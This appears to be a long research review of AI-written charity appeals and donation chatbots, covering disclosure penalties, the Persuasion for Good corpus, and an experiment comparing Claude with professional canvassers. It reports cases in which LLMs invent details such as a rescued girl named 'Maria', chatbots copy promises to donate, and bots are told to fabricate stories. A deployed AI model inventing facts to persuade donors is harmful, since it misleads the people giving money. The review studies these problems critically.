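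They first used software to label the main emotion in each half of more than 14,000 medical pitches as sadness, fear, caring or none. Pitches that began sadly and ended with caring tended to raise a larger share of their goal. Those that began sadly and stayed sad, or turned fearful, did no better than usual. Pitches that began with none of these emotions and ended in fear did worse.

These patterns might have little to do with the writing. As Knight and colleagues point out, people may write frightened endings because they already have good reason to expect to miss their goal. So the team picked 40 pitches at random and had them rewritten to follow particular sequences, keeping the content otherwise the same. Ordinary people recruited online did some of the rewriting alone and some with an LLM, and the LLM also did some alone. Other participants then rated how persuasive the rewritten pitches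 were.

People working alone generally failed to improve the pitches, which the team attributes to lack of skill. People working with the LLM succeeded, and their pitches that moved from sadness to caring were rated clearly more persuasive than the originals. The LLM's own versions could also score higher, but this seems to be partly because it changed the information in the pitch. Such changes undermine the experiment, which was meant to vary only the emotion. They could do more harm in a real fundraiser, since a new detail about somebody's illness may well be false. The people working with the LLM apparently contributed as much by keeping the information accurate as by making the pitch moving.

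The researchers also asked the LLM for "placebo" rewrites, with no instruction about emotion, and these were no more persuasive than the originals. A family that simply asks a chatbot to improve its pitch may therefore get one that reads more smoothly but is no more persuasive. The benefit seems to have come from the advice about what story to tell, which the LLM helped people with no special talent to follow.

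Results for two of the other sequences did not match the pattern on GoFundMe. Pitches rewritten to begin neutrally and end in fear became more persuasive, although such pitches had raised less on the site. Rewriting pitches to move from sadness to a neutral ending made no difference, although such pitches had raised more. Knight and colleagues conclude that something other than the writing had distorted the patterns on the website. That is plausible, but the results may also differ because the rewritten pitches were judged by ratings rather than by money raised.

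In a follow-up study, the team found that the rewrites worked almost entirely by making readers identify more with the person in need. But Moche and his co-authors found that readers' feelings can change without their pledges rising. The sadness-to-caring sequence has better support than the others because it did well both in the ratings and on the website, but the rewriting experiment measured persuasiveness, and nobody in it had to give any money. The people who used AI in that experiment were everyday internet users, but *Only Connect*, the Marketing Science Institute's summary for marketers, calls them "professionals" and says in its title that emotion sequences "drive charitable donations".

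### Why the Tilburg posts gave AI a lead

The simplest explanation for the ties is that most experiments of this size would miss a lead as small as the one at Tilburg. In the second Tilburg experiment, the AI's lead was about 0.13 standard deviations. In the WWF experiment, the reported gap between men's and women's gifts implies a standard deviation of about 54p, so the same lead would be about 7p. With 80 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between two ads extends about 17p either way, nearly a quarter of the average gift. The WWF experiment had roughly a one in eight chance of detecting a 7p lead, and would have needed about 930 people in each group to have the usual four in five chance.

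The Tilburg design also made small differences easier to see, because each reader gave to both the AI's posts and people's, which removes most of the noise from differences in how generous readers are. Researchers can get some of this advantage without putting two appeals side by side. Dube (2025), in *Persuasion Through AI-Enhanced Communication*, registered an experiment in which 180 people repeatedly decide how much money to share with a stranger. The stranger sends no message in some rounds, writes one himself in others, and can use an AI to help him write it in the rest. Each person makes four decisions of each kind, so the researchers can compare the same person's decisions across all three. However, the money goes to another participant, not to a charity.

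But more participants might not turn the ties into wins for AI, because the WWF ads did not compete with other charities for readers' money. Each reader saw only one charity and decided how much money to keep. A reader who usually gives away half of any windfall will still give half after seeing a slightly better ad.

The choice of model may also matter. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the WWF ads, was much weaker than the model that wrote the Tilburg posts. A stronger model might have written better ads, but readers seemed indifferent to what the ads said, so the improvement might have had little effect.

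The skill of the human writers is a less convincing explanation for why AI tied with the WWF's writers. They had more relevant jobs than the lay writers at Tilburg, but the unaided writers' English ads were the only ones that seemed to do worse than the mission statement.

Greater length could help or hurt an appeal. The Tilburg posts were so short that a single clumsy phrase made up much of what readers saw. A letter or a 180-word ad gives a good writer more room to make a case, but bored readers may skip much of it. None of these experiments had the same writers produce both short and long appeals, so the results do not isolate the effect of length.

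A charity that tests an AI-written letter or email against a human-written one on its own donors will probably need thousands of names on its list to learn which is better.

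## What donors do when they know an AI is asking

In Niu and colleagues' experiment, letters stopped raising money once donors learned that AI had written or edited them. Most experiments likewise find that donors give less when a charity says AI helped to make its appeal. But when a charity openly presents an AI as the fundraiser, donors give about as much as they would to a person, although this depends a lot on how the AI talks.

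### Admitting that AI made the appeal

Larry Zhiming Xu, a communication researcher at Marquette University, and his colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite more than 900 medical appeals from GoFundMe to make them more effective. *To believe or not to believe?* compares the rewrites with the human-written originals. According to Marquette Today, the rewrites were 37% shorter, and text-analysis software scored them as 10.5% more emotional and 15.4% less authentic. They scored lower on authenticity because they had fewer of the flaws and spontaneous touches of ordinary speech.

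The team then ran an experiment with 601 people. *When Transparency Is Costly* (Xu, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment. Participants read a story by either a person or an AI, and the researchers told only some of each group who had written it. When they hid the author, the AI's stories aroused about as much empathy as the human ones, and readers couldn't tell them apart. So the lack of authenticity that the software detected did no obvious harm. But when readers knew an AI had written the story, they felt less empathy and gave 22.5% less. They also judged the appeal less reliable and felt less trust towards it.

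The 22.5% figure is rough because each of the four groups had about 150 people. If gifts varied as much relative to their average as they did in Biswas and colleagues' test of ads for the WWF (average 72p, standard deviation about 54p), the 95% interval for a comparison of two groups would run from about 5% to 40%.

*AI's Hidden Price* (Zhao, Zhou and Chen, *Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) also found a penalty for disclosing AI use, in a larger series of experiments. Russell James of Texas Tech University summarises it for fundraisers in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. In the first test, Facebook users saw the same charity appeal and image, with or without a note saying that AI had generated the image. The note cut clicks by about 25%. In the second, people read an appeal and learned either that the charity's staff had written it or that the charity had used AI. Those who heard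 about the AI intended to give less.

The third test changed only the description of the charity. In one version, staff handled routine tasks such as targeting donors and designing fundraising activities, while in the other, the charity often used AI tools for these tasks. Donations were lower in the AI version too, which suggests that a charity could lose money by mentioning that it uses AI to choose whom to contact, even if people write all its letters.

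The 25% drop was in Facebook clicks, and donations might fall by less, because the people a label puts off may be the ones who would have clicked and given nothing. If Facebook's algorithm also chose who saw each version, as it did with the travel ads described earlier, part of the drop could come from a difference in audience.

Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, showed 180 Americans a WWF ad with an AI-made image. One group saw the caption "Generated by artificial intelligence" and the other saw a false caption, "Generated by a professional wildlife photographer". Participants then decided how much of a possible $2 bonus to give to the WWF, and the researchers paid out 36 of the bonuses, chosen at random. People told that the image was AI-generated gave $1.20 on average, about a quarter less than the $1.61 given by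 those told it was a photographer's work (p = 0.046).

These numbers are inconsistent, however. If gifts lie between $0 and $2 and average $1.61, their standard deviation can't exceed about $0.79, even if everybody gives all or nothing, but Baek and colleagues report $1.35. Either they misreported a figure or the scale was not the one they describe. Since the p-value is only just below 0.05, somebody should check the data before relying on the result.

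The choice of caption also makes the AI look worse, because a professional wildlife photographer is an impressive person to credit. Some of the gap may exist because the photographer's caption helped the appeal, not because the AI caption hurt it. An earlier study by the same researchers, with 226 people, made a fairer comparison because the other group saw no caption. The AI caption still lowered the ad's credibility from 4.19 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale, but nobody in that study gave any money.

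Pictures may be a special case. A wildlife photograph is evidence that an animal was there, and a label saying that AI made the picture removes that evidence, whereas a letter makes the same claims whoever wrote it. The University of East Anglia reports from its research on charities' AI images that donors often reject them because they want an "authentic witness". This is a problem for charities that use AI images to spare people the distress of being photographed for a campaign. Labels don't seem to satisfy the critics. According to Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), 85% of the images in that research had proper labels, and audiences still searched them for flaws and questioned the ethics of using AI. But so few images were unlabelled that we can't tell from the research whether labelling made the reaction better or worse.

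### Why the label costs money

Zhao and his co-authors attribute the penalty to what donors infer about the charity. Their participants rated a charity that used AI as less authentic, genuine and sincere, and thought it cared more about hitting financial targets than about helping people. James compares an AI-written appeal to a message that a friend had a machine write.

Baek and colleagues instead attribute the loss to lower credibility, and Xu to lower empathy. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), which describes data from four studies, attributes it to suspicion that the charity is trying to manipulate people.

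Each team seems to have found support for whichever mechanism it measured. This is understandable, because a reader who dislikes an appeal will probably mark it down on every question, whether about sincerity, credibility or manipulation. The usual statistical method, mediation analysis, checks whether the label changes a rating and whether worse ratings go with smaller gifts. By this method, credibility accounted for the entire difference in giving in Baek's bonus experiment. But the researchers randomised only the label, not credibility, so a general dislike of AI could have lowered both the credibility ratings and the gifts.

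Better evidence comes from studies that directly change the motive donors suspect. In a follow-up test by Zhao and his co-authors, the charity said that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children", and the penalty disappeared. In the third of the four studies in *Mitigating the Negative Effect*, a charity that said AI design saved on overheads also lost much less, but in the fourth, the benefit of this explanation depended on the charity's size. Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023) likewise found in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* that charities gain from making clear their ethical motives for using AI images. In extraordinary circumstances, people accepted such images about as readily as real ones.

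These results fit the idea that donors worry about why the charity used AI. But a promise to cut costs and help more children might raise just as much extra money in an appeal that had nothing to do with AI. In that case the promise would offset the penalty without easing that worry. Researchers could test this by adding the same promise to an appeal written by the charity's own staff and seeing whether gifts rise there too.

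The last experiment in the series compared a charity with a company. Some people could get a canvas bag by donating any amount to a children's charity. Others could buy the bag at any price they liked from a company that passed the money on to a children's charity. Disclosing that the campaign used AI reduced payments to the charity but not to the company. If people simply disliked AI, payments to both should have fallen.

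AI labels can hurt companies too. *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* (2025), a news summary of research at New York University and Emory University, reports that labels cut clicks on ads by 31.5%, a bigger drop than the Facebook label caused for the charity. Perhaps buyers of the bag didn't care about AI because they could see what they were getting, whereas donors have to trust the charity to do something useful that they won't see.

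### When the AI is the fundraiser

Researchers had already varied the stated identity of much simpler donation chatbots, but today's AI tells stories well enough to make a comparison with human fundraisers interesting. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025), by Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and co-authors at Renmin University of China, makes that comparison.

In their first experiment, 345 people read about a fictional girl with a serious illness. The story was either in the first person ("I") or in the third ("she"), and the researchers presented it as coming from either an AI or a human fundraiser. Participants had 100 tokens to keep or give away, which the researchers later converted into real money. Chicago Booth reports the average gifts:

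| | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

The AI did much better with "I" than with "she", while the human did much better with "she". Averaged across both styles, the AI raised 57.3 tokens and the human 62.5, a barely statistically significant difference. The gap between the best AI version and the best human one is about the same size, but it is based on half as many people and could easily be chance. A charity that is open about using an AI would therefore lose little or nothing if the AI wrote with "I", but could lose more than a third of its donations if it wrote with "she".

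Talhelm had predicted the opposite, because an AI that says "I" sounds strange. His explanation is that a first-person story gives donors an individual to care about, while the AI's apparent objectivity removes the suspicion they would feel towards a person asking for money. Participants did rate human fundraisers as more manipulative than AI ones, even when the appeal was the same. The pattern appeared again in the second experiment, in which 355 people read about an orphaned student with medical debts, and empathy accounted for it. In the third, 663 people read about a disaster, and the pattern disappeared when the victims were an anonymous group.

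This seems to contradict *Mitigating the Negative Effect*, where disclosing AI use made donors suspect manipulation. Both results could hold if donors think an AI has nothing to gain by asking but a charity has something to gain by using one. That explanation is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two situations.

The effects are also almost implausibly large. The standard errors that Chicago Booth reports imply that the standard deviation of the gifts was about 23 tokens, so changing the pronoun raised giving when the AI asked and lowered it when the human asked, by a d of slightly more than 1 in each case. Saeri and colleagues estimated a d of about 0.16 for the average fundraising technique. If a pronoun had six times the effect of a typical technique, human fundraisers would probably have noticed long ago that saying "I" reduces gifts. The pattern may well be real, but other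 researchers should repeat the experiment before a charity rewrites its appeals.

Chicago Booth says that disclosure "isn't the tradeoff people assume", because AI messages meant to pass as human did worse in this research, but it gives no figures for that comparison. The main experiments can't show whether this is right, because everyone who read an AI's appeal knew that an AI had written it.

*When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025) varied the content of the message instead of the pronoun. In its first study, 277 people in China read a message from either "CharityGPT" or a human representative about a plan to plant trees in the desert. The abstract version spoke of "a heart willing to sow seeds" and a greener planet for future generations. The concrete one named the desert, promised a million saplings, and said that local farmers would look after them and two forestry workers would check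 their growth. In the second study, 299 people read a customer's three questions to a scholarship charity and the replies. Participants rated their willingness to donate from 1 to 7:

| | AI, concrete | AI, abstract | Human, concrete | Human, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree planting | 5.95 | 5.59 | 5.48 | 5.72 |
| Scholarships | 5.94 | 5.15 | 5.31 | 5.51 |

In both studies, the AI did significantly better with concrete wording than with abstract wording, while the wording made no clear difference to willingness to give when the representative was human. On average, an AI that was identified as one did no worse than a person. With concrete wording, people trusted the charity more when the AI was speaking than when a person was. The paper argues that people expect a machine to be good at details and find it less believable when it talks about values and hope. According to the paper's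 abstract, a more human appearance made the AI's abstract messages more believable.

The concrete and abstract replies differed in content as well as wording, though. The scholarship charity's concrete replies promised auditable accounts, annual reports and regular updates on what each donation had bought, while the abstract ones offered little more than good intentions. A charity with an AI chatbot should probably have it give this sort of information, but the effect may come from the information rather than the concrete style. Oddly, the same information made no difference when the representative was human. Participants also read a ready-made exchange instead of chatting themselves, and the studies measured intentions to donate, which predict gifts only moderately well.

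### Policy messages with the same label

Research suggests that disclosing AI authorship matters much less in political persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

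The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80).

At the worst end of these intervals, the AI label reduced the message's effect by about 18% compared with no label, and by about 30% compared with the human label. The 22.5% fall in the crowdfunding experiment is a share of the whole gift rather than of what the appeal added, so it isn't comparable with these figures. In the earlier example, people give 40 cents without an appeal and 50 cents with one. A 22.5% fall would reduce the 50 cents to about 39, removing the appeal's entire effect. Niu and colleagues found that the label did remove the entire effect of their letters. The difference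 between the two kinds of experiment is therefore too big for small samples to explain.

The difference could still come from the study designs. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert trained in US policy, while a charity's label usually says only that AI made something. They also chose little-discussed issues and used factual, logical messages with the errors corrected by hand. They suggest that labels may have unusually little effect on such messages and could weaken more personal appeals more. A story about a sick relative is one of those more personal appeals.

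The chatbot studies support this explanation, because they asked for donations and still found no penalty for an AI that stuck to practical details. This suggests that the kind of message matters, not whether it asks for money. Talhelm's first experiment doesn't fit, since his AI told a sad story in the first person and did very well. But it was openly an AI fundraiser from the start, so nobody had to wonder why a charity had used AI to write its own letter.

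Suspicion of a charity's motives is the best reason to think that giving really does differ from other persuasion. The policy messages had no organisation behind them, so readers had nobody to suspect of laziness or greed. Somebody who learns that an AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes can still check the argument, but a donor can't check a charity's sincerity in the same way. The bag experiment also suggests that people hold charities to a higher standard than companies. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it. To find out, researchers would need to test a factual and an emotional message for both a policy and a charity, each with and without the same label.

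Older participants were an exception in the policy experiment. They moved 3.13 points less under an AI label than under a human expert label, a difference of about a third of the average effect. This should worry charities, because many depend on older donors.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

Online experiments can't show how people behave on a real website with their own money. Kickstarter, where people fund creative projects and usually get a product in return, began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI on 29 August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026) used this rule as a natural experiment in *How to Disclose?*. They took 35,832 projects that ended within about a year before or after the rule began and used keywords to identify those related to AI. They then compared how fundraising changed for these projects and for all the others, to avoid mistaking a bad year for the whole site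 for an effect of the rule.

Wang and Liang report that funds for the AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to the other group (a difference of −0.507 on a natural-log scale). The number of backers fell by 23.9%. Before the rule, the two groups had followed similar trends.

The logarithm exaggerates the importance of projects that raise nothing, which can make this penalty look much larger than the one in the charity experiments. A typical project on the site raised about $1,700 from 36 backers. If 7% of AI-related projects had dropped from those figures to zero, both averages would have fallen by roughly the amounts Wang and Liang found, but the total money raised would have fallen by far less than 40%.

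The keyword search also picked up many projects that disclosed nothing. After the rule took effect, 1,220 projects declared that they used AI. If AI-related projects were as common then as over the whole period, there were about 3,000 of them, so fewer than half carried a disclosure. Some of the fall may therefore reflect growing weariness with AI products in 2023 and 2024, or many more poor ones, either of which would have hurt these projects even without the rule.

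The study is more helpful on how to disclose AI use. Projects lost more when AI did most of the work, and less when their creators explained in detail what the AI did or wrote about it in a personal and honest way. Gushing about AI increased the loss. Follow-up experiments found that this was because people suspected the creator of exaggerating and then doubted the creator's competence. A backer who wants a board game to arrive has good reason to care about competence. Donors to a sick child probably care more about whether the story is true, but a specific explanation of what the AI did should help reassure them too.

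### What donors say about AI

Donors see both drawbacks and benefits in charities' use of AI, although surveys give the impression that they would punish charities severely for it. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Do Donors Feel About A.I.?* describes a survey by Koshy and Chappell in which 60% of respondents cited a lack of human touch, along with risks to data security. But the respondents also thought AI could help charities detect fraud, run better and raise more money. Donors may therefore accept AI that checks a charity's accounts even if they object to chatting with it.

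The 60% is a poor guide to how much money a charity would lose. People answering a survey are judging AI in general, with nothing at stake. Donors reading an appeal are deciding whether to help a particular child or forest, and those who dislike AI may dislike refusing the child even more. In the crowdfunding experiment, disclosure reduced gifts by less than a quarter. The survey also brings up AI, which an unlabelled appeal doesn't. Gallegos and colleagues gave some participants an AI-written message with no label, and when asked, only 31% of these participants thought it came from an AI.

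Talhelm thinks people may be more open to AI than they admit. He compares this to the last years of the Soviet Union, when many people privately doubted communism but assumed everybody else believed in it. That might explain why people don't say in public that they like AI, but it is less convincing for anonymous surveys, where nobody has to pretend. A simpler explanation is that people are bad at predicting what they will do.

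Some charities will decide not to disclose their use of AI, but they may lose trust if people find out later. Long et al., in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested public health messages and found that disclosing AI at the outset made a message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility. When people found out afterwards, they trusted the source much less and thought it less transparent.

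If disclosing its use of AI would lose a charity 22.5% of its gifts, and being caught hiding it would lose half, then, even leaving honesty aside, hiding it raises more money on average only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. If donors who feel deceived stop giving for good, that chance would have to be much lower. And if a sentence explaining why the charity used AI prevents the loss from disclosure, as Zhao and his co-authors found, the charity gains nothing by hiding it.

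## Early donation chatbots and the Persuasion for Good conversations

Donors in most of the experiments so far could read an appeal but not answer it. Several years before today's LLMs, computer scientists began building chatbots that ask for donations in conversation. Many of these chatbots rely on one collection of conversations between people, which Wang, Shi and colleagues gathered for *Persuasion for Good* (2019) so that machines could learn how people persuade each other to give. The collection is a good record of how people ask for money, but it provides little evidence about which ways of asking work. Researchers have seldom tested the chatbots built on it with real money.

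### One worker asks another

Wang and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly chose one of each pair to be the persuader. Persuaders had to get their partners to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children, and received tips on how to do it. The partners knew only that they would be talking about a charity. After at least ten turns of conversation, both people privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to the whole payment.

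In one of the 1,017 conversations, the persuader asks the other worker whether she cares about children's rights and describes children growing up amid violence in Syria. The other worker asks whether the charity is the one that lets people "sponsor" a child, and whether the money would come out of their pay. The persuader says it would, and promises to donate too. When she offers to match the persuader's gift, the persuader replies that if she gives her full 30 cents, it would be wrong for the persuader to give less. She mentions a small charity that she and her husband run in the Philippines, and they agree to give 30 cents each.

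Of the people being persuaded, 54% gave something, but without a control group we can't tell how much of this was due to persuasion. Of the persuaders, 42% also gave, although nobody was assigned to persuade them. They may have talked themselves into it, but it seems likely that many of their partners would also have given without much persuasion.

In the 300 conversations the team studied most closely, 236 people agreed to donate, but when they entered their donations privately, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper gives these as 43% and 11%, but 88 is 37% of 236, so at least one figure is wrong.) Judging a chatbot by what people agree to during the chat would therefore make it look much better than it is.

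### Strategies that went with giving

Four research assistants labelled every sentence the persuaders wrote in those 300 conversations, using a list of ten strategies. Seven were appeals: appealing to logic, appealing to emotion, appealing to the charity's credibility, asking for a tiny sum first ("foot in the door"), promising to make a donation of one's own ("self-modelling"), telling a personal story, and explaining how the donation works ("donation information"). The other three were questions about the charity, about donating, and about the partner's own life.

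Wang and colleagues then tested whether each strategy was linked to a higher chance of giving among 252 of the people being persuaded. Only donation information had a statistically significant link. But they tested ten strategies without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if none of the ten made any difference, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent.

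Wang and colleagues point out that the link could also run the other way, because people who already want to give are more likely to ask how. This happened in the conversation above, where the persuader explained, in answer to her question, that the money came out of their pay.

Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, revisited the question using all 1,017 conversations. They had three LLMs sort the persuaders' 10,600 messages into 41 strategies in 11 broad categories. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 11 categories was significantly linked to giving. Together, the categories barely predicted who would give, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. Adding how positive and interested the other person sounded raised this to 0.08, which is still low.

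Some of the narrower strategies did better or worse than average:

| Strategy | Gave when the persuader used it | Gave when the persuader did not |
|---|---|---|
| Making the other person feel guilty | 32.7% | 56.0% |
| Reciprocity, such as offering to match a gift | 72.2% | 52.2% |
| Appealing to commitment and consistency | 63.5% | 51.2% |

The guilt result is the most reliable of the three, because the gap was about 23 percentage points whichever LLM labelled the conversations. But the labels often differed. One model labelled 104 conversations as containing guilt, the other two labelled 35 and 36, and only 16 conversations received the label from all three. The reciprocity result was significant with labels from two of the three models.

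Petrova and colleagues suggest that chatbots may do better to avoid guilt, since people resist when they feel pushed. This is sensible advice, but the gap in donation rates between people who heard guilt appeals and those who didn't could be just as large if guilt had no effect. Suppose that it has none, and that half of 1,000 people are willing donors, 80% of whom will give, while the other half are reluctant, 30% of whom will give. Suppose also that persuaders mostly try guilt when they meet resistance, so they use it on 90 reluctant people and 10 willing ones. Of these 100 people, 35% give (27 reluctant and 8 willing), compared with 57% of the other 900. These rates are close to the real ones.

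The timing of guilt fits this explanation. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 46% gave, compared with 34% when it first appeared in the middle and 16% when it first appeared late. Only the last figure was significantly below the 56% for conversations without guilt. A persuader whose partner has happily agreed to give has no reason to use guilt near the end. Similarly, the paper's example of reciprocity starts with "That's great!", so the partner had probably just said something encouraging.

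Petrova and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that guilt was still associated with less giving after they controlled for how positive and interested the other person sounded, but tone is an imperfect guide to how willing someone was to give at the start. To find out whether guilt backfires, researchers would have to randomly assign some persuaders to use it and others to avoid it.

The gift amounts recorded in the corpus also seem unreliable. Petrova and colleagues put the average gift at $2.17, while Wang and colleagues reported 35 cents. Nobody was supposed to give more than the payment for the task, which was only 30 cents in the conversation above. Some of the larger amounts are therefore probably errors, so it is safer to analyse whether people gave than how much they gave.

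### "Jessie" and "Jessie (bot)"

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, used the Persuasion for Good conversations to build a chatbot that asked 790 people to give Save the Children some of the $2 they earned for taking part. The chatbot followed a fixed plan, making its appeals in order with sentences that human persuaders had written. It asked some people a few questions before the appeals. If somebody agreed to give, it asked for more.

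A random half of the participants saw the name "Jessie" beside each message, and the rest saw "Jessie (bot)". The label had almost no effect on whether people thought Jessie was human. When asked afterwards, 34% of the "Jessie" group and 36% of the "Jessie (bot)" group thought so.

People who thought they had talked to a human were more likely to give. Shi and colleagues conclude that giving depends on who people think is asking, not on what the label says. But, as with the guesses about the WWF ads, nobody randomised what people believed, and refusing to give could itself have made them suspect a bot. The chatbot kept making appeals until the person agreed or it had none left, so somebody who agreed at once would have seen far fewer of them. One participant decided it was a bot because it "kept asking repeatedly".

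The team also looked only at people who believed the label they saw, and among them, fewer donated after talking to "Jessie (bot)" than to "Jessie". This comparison has the same weakness, because it compares the third of the "Jessie" group who found the chatbot convincingly human with the people in the "Jessie (bot)" group who did not. The experiments that told donors outright about AI are better evidence on disclosure.

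In the same smaller group, people who thought they were talking to a human were more likely to donate a different amount than they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that people promise more when talking to a person because they want to look generous. If so, a chatbot would get fewer empty promises than a human fundraiser but might raise almost as much money.

In total, 45% of participants donated after talking to the fairly crude chatbot, compared with 54% after talking to a person. The gap could have other causes, because the two studies recruited different people at different times and participants were not randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot.

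### Checking the chatbot's facts

Later chatbots were more fluent. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, built one that responded to what the user had just said before making its next appeal. Users rated it above a simpler chatbot on every measure, including competence and friendliness. But because it had learned from human persuaders, it also copied their promises to donate, which a chatbot cannot keep.

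LLMs don't need example conversations to be persuasive, but they make things up. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes an LLM that invented a girl called Maria whom Save the Children had supposedly rescued from poverty. The paper's system, PersuaBot, identifies the purpose of each part of a draft reply and checks its claims against the charity's website. If a claim has no support, PersuaBot searches the website for a fact that serves the same purpose. To keep a story in the appeal, it replaced Maria with two sisters in Yemen whom the charity had helped after a landmine injured them.

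The team tested PersuaBot on 160 paid workers, who played the part of potential donors. Each worker chatted with one of four chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5:

| | Persuasiveness | Claims with factual support |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 3.9 | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 without fact-checking | 3.5 | 76.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' chatbot | 3.3 | 79.9% |
| A chatbot designed for factual accuracy | 3.1 | 88.8% |

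With only 40 workers per chatbot, PersuaBot's lead over plain GPT-3.5 could be due to chance, but its lead over the other two is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that sticking to the facts makes a chatbot less persuasive. However, about one in eighteen of PersuaBot's claims was still unsupported, and a charity using it would be responsible for each of them.

Furumai and colleagues also had LLMs play "soft" and "tough" donors. The simulated donors explained their doubts, which gave the chatbots something to respond to. When some real people just said they would not donate, the chatbots started repeating themselves. A chatbot that does well with simulated donors may do worse with people who don't want to talk.

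### The gloomy chatbot

In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, eight personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people in the UK and the EU chatted with one version for three minutes about a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give it.

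The pessimistic chatbots, told to dwell on loss and never mention hope, left people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and less competent to them. People still tended to donate more to these chatbots, although the researchers had predicted that optimism would raise more. The difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.05), and donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities as a whole. No real money was involved, so this is weak evidence that charities should use pessimistic appeals.

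The result is more useful as a warning against treating correlations as causes. Across all participants, each extra point of trust in the chatbot was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If those ratings drove giving, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person, but they raised more. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to give, so some may have rated it highly because they had just donated generously.

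Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave to feel better, but didn't test this. They worry that chatbots could exploit this motive by deliberately making people miserable. The chatbots in the experiment were also told to invent realistic figures and stories, which PersuaBot is designed to prevent.

### Scores without donors

Much of the other work on the corpus involves no new donors. Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, trained a system to choose better replies for the persuader. They report that a different reply would have raised $1 in a conversation that raised 5 cents. The $1 is a model's estimate, not an actual donation, and the model learned from conversations in which persuaders adapted to their partners. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) takes a similar approach.

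Other researchers use the conversations to test whether AI can recognise persuasion. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) has LLMs guess the donation from the persuader's messages alone. One of its prompts gave the usual donation as around $2, nearly six times the average Wang and colleagues reported. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained simple detectors on an LLM's internal activity to track how persuaded someone is during a conversation. They counted everyone who donated as persuaded, including any who would have given anyway. In one conversation, their detector correctly identified a refusal but then mistook a friendly goodbye for successful persuasion.

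These methods are reasonable for building better chatbots, and much cheaper than recruiting donors, but they don't show whether a chatbot raises as much as a person. Shi and colleagues measured real gifts but used no human persuaders, while Furumai and colleagues compared chatbots only with each other and measured no gifts. A fair test would give people the same payment, randomly assign them to a chatbot, a human fundraiser or an unrelated chat, and count what they gave. Researchers did not test an AI against professional fundraisers for Save the Children until 2026.

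## Professional fundraisers against an AI in live chat

An AI raised far more than professional fundraisers when both asked for donations to the same charity in typed conversations. The experiment was the last of four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. It is better evidence than any earlier chatbot experiment that AI can outdo skilled people at asking for donations, because it used real money, a control group and professional fundraisers. But the fundraisers had to type, which is not how they usually work.

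### Eighteen canvassers and one AI

The fundraisers were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers picked Save the Children because these canvassers were best equipped to raise money for it. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 to the four most persuasive. The canvassers had a week's notice to prepare, but no paid preparation or practice conversations.

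The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had been the most consistent performer in the paper's earlier studies, which were about policy questions. The researchers told it to use a single strategy, "impact-efficacy", which means giving people concrete facts about what their donation would achieve. Earlier work had found this strategy effective at getting people to act. An AI following it should talk about what a small gift can do for a child rather than how guilty people will feel if they refuse.

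The participants were 2,888 people from Prolific, who earned about £12 an hour. Software randomly assigned each person on arrival to the AI, a canvasser or a control group. The 341 people in the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The canvassers held 1,020 conversations, or about 57 each, and Claude held roughly 1,500.

A conversation could last up to ten turns, each a message from the participant and a reply. Participants could leave after the second turn, but the median conversation with a fundraiser lasted five turns and ten minutes. Every participant then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

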